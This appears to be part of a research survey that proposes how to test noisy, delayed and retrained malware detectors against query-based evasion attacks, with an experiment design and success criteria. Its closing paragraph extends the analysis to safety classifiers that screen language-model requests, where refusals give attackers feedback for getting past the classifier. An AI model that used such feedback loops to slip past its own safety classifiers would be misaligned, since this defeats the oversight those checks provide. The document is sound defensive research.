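A report on a noisy defence should let readers distinguish a slower attack from a failed one, and compare the gain in security with the cost to honest users. It needs at least the following:

- **Success plotted against queries.** The curve should continue until it levels off. Rashid and Such plot evasion of malware detectors against queries, which shows how early most attacks succeed.
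- **Fixed and enlarged budgets.** When Nguyen and colleagues let an attacker repeat each query M times, they tested both 1,000 queries and M × 1,000. The fixed budget shows what happens under a hard cap, and the enlarged one shows whether averaging defeats the noise.
- **Enough averaging.** *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain beyond ten draws. In *DRIFT* (2025), however, going from 10 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by another 6.3 points at the largest change allowed. The tester should add draws until the result stops changing.
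- **Larger attacker steps.** The tester should tune the distance between compared inputs separately for each noise level.
- **A label-only attack.** Without one, a defence that changes only the scores can look much stronger than it is.
- **The best attack on each input.** Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. With a random classifier, the tester also has to recheck each success, since every extra attack is another chance of a lucky pass.
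- **Clean accuracy and false alarms.** A false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files, too few to measure. With 100,000 files the tester would expect about 100, give or take 10.

### An experiment on noise, delay and retraining

The largest gap in the evidence concerns delay, and a simulation could fill much of it. A malware detector suits this test better than an intrusion detector that has to pass or block traffic immediately. The tester can give each answer a release time on a simulated clock and withhold it from the attacker until then, so testing a seven-day delay doesn't require waiting seven days. The attacks can change lists of features instead of real programs, as in several earlier studies, so the experiment produces no working malware.

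| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Noise | None, or enough to change the verdict on 0.1%, 1% or 5% of harmless files, each in a fresh and a fixed version |
| Delay | None, 1 hour, 1 day, 7 days |
| Retraining | Never, every 30 days, every 7 days, every 7 days with the attacker's past queries added |
| Attacker | Label-only search with averaging, search in batches, surrogate model, policy trained on a stand-in |

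Each attacker should know the defence and tune the attack on separate data. A limit of 3,000 queries per file seems reasonable. The attack in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) needed at most 494 queries for most of its samples against a detector of malicious PDF files, and Demetrio and colleagues allowed 3,000 queries, in 300 rounds of ten, for their attacks on Windows malware detectors. If feedback were delayed by one day, 300 rounds would take 300 days, and a detector retrained weekly would be retrained more than 40 times in that period.

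The settings give 448 combinations. With 400 malicious files in each, the experiment needs about 179,000 attacks and at most 538 million queries. At a millisecond each, that many queries would take about six days on one processor, plus the time to train the models. The standard error of each success rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points.

The tester should also add a charge for time to Debenedetti and colleagues' formula for the attacker's bill:

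cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged + T · c_day,

where T is the length of the attack in days and c_day is what a day of waiting costs the attacker. Time matters even without a deliberate delay. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), the attack spent most of its running time querying the detector.

A defence can be measured by the number of flagged queries attackers make per evasion, counting those from failed attacks. Suppose attacks average 90 flagged queries each and succeed 80% of the time, which gives about 113 flagged queries per evasion. If noise doubles the flagged queries per attack and lowers the success rate to 60%, the figure rises to 300. The success rate alone would make this defence look much less effective.

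The tester should also compare each noisy detector with a noise-free one whose threshold has been lowered until it produces the same number of false alarms. This comparison is needed because a defender who accepts extra false alarms could make the ordinary detector stricter instead of adding noise.

### Results that would count for and against the defence

The tester should define success before the experiment. One reasonable standard is that the most successful attacker spends at least ten times as much per evasion as against the stricter noise-free detector. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops the tester from choosing a standard to fit the results. The advantage should also remain when the attacker gets three times as many queries, and unaltered malware should not get through more often when the attacker resubmits it.

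Several results would count against the defence:

- The attacker recovers by averaging, taking larger steps or sending larger batches.
- The stricter noise-free detector does as well.
- The policy trained on a stand-in evades almost as often as before.
- The delay lets through more malware than the slower attacks prevent.

If a defence works as well with fixed noise as with fresh noise, that would be evidence against the value of randomness, but not against the value of noise. Delay and retraining need the same kind of check, because a combined defence is worthwhile only if it works better than its best single component.

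A simulation can't show how long real attackers would wait before giving up. An online service could study that by randomly assigning suspected accounts to immediate or delayed enforcement, but it would have to limit the harm those accounts could do in the meantime.

### Missing measurements

No study discussed here varied the delay alone. Liu and colleagues' tests of NetMasquerade come closest, but they varied noise and query limits, not delay.

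In theory, adding noise to delayed feedback lengthens an attack only if there is a limit on how many queries the attacker can send at once. If a search needs 300 rounds of ten queries, with a one-day delay after each round, it takes 300 days. If noise forces the attacker to send each query three times, the search still takes 300 days when all 30 queries in a round can be sent together, but 900 days when the service accepts only ten queries a day. An experiment would need to test whether real limits on accounts can enforce such a cap.

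**Noise combined with stateful detection.** Rashid and Such's tests of MalProtect come closest to testing this combination, but their attackers did not average repeated answers. A useful test would measure how many accounts an attacker loses per evasion as the noise increases. It should also include honest users, because a developer whose harmless program gets a random "malicious" verdict may submit it again, and a stateful detector could flag the resubmission as an attack.

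Most of the experiments run one attack at a time, so they don't test long campaigns by cooperating attackers. Ten attackers who share their answers could split 400 repeated queries into 40 each, which would weaken limits on individual accounts. They would still wait as long for each round of answers. In a campaign of several months, they could also wait for a stateful detector to discard old queries, or train a new surrogate after each update. A test could vary the size of the group and count evasions per month, with realistic harmless traffic mixed in.

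Companies that offer language models can use classifiers to screen requests and replies, and a refusal gives the sender feedback. None of the measurements here comes from such a classifier. Results for image classifiers may not apply, partly because an attacker has to change text by whole words or characters. The feedback may be noisy even without a deliberate defence, because the model's replies can vary and the sender may not know whether the classifier or the model itself refused. Honest users often rephrase a refused request, so a test would also need to measure how often the defence blocks them.
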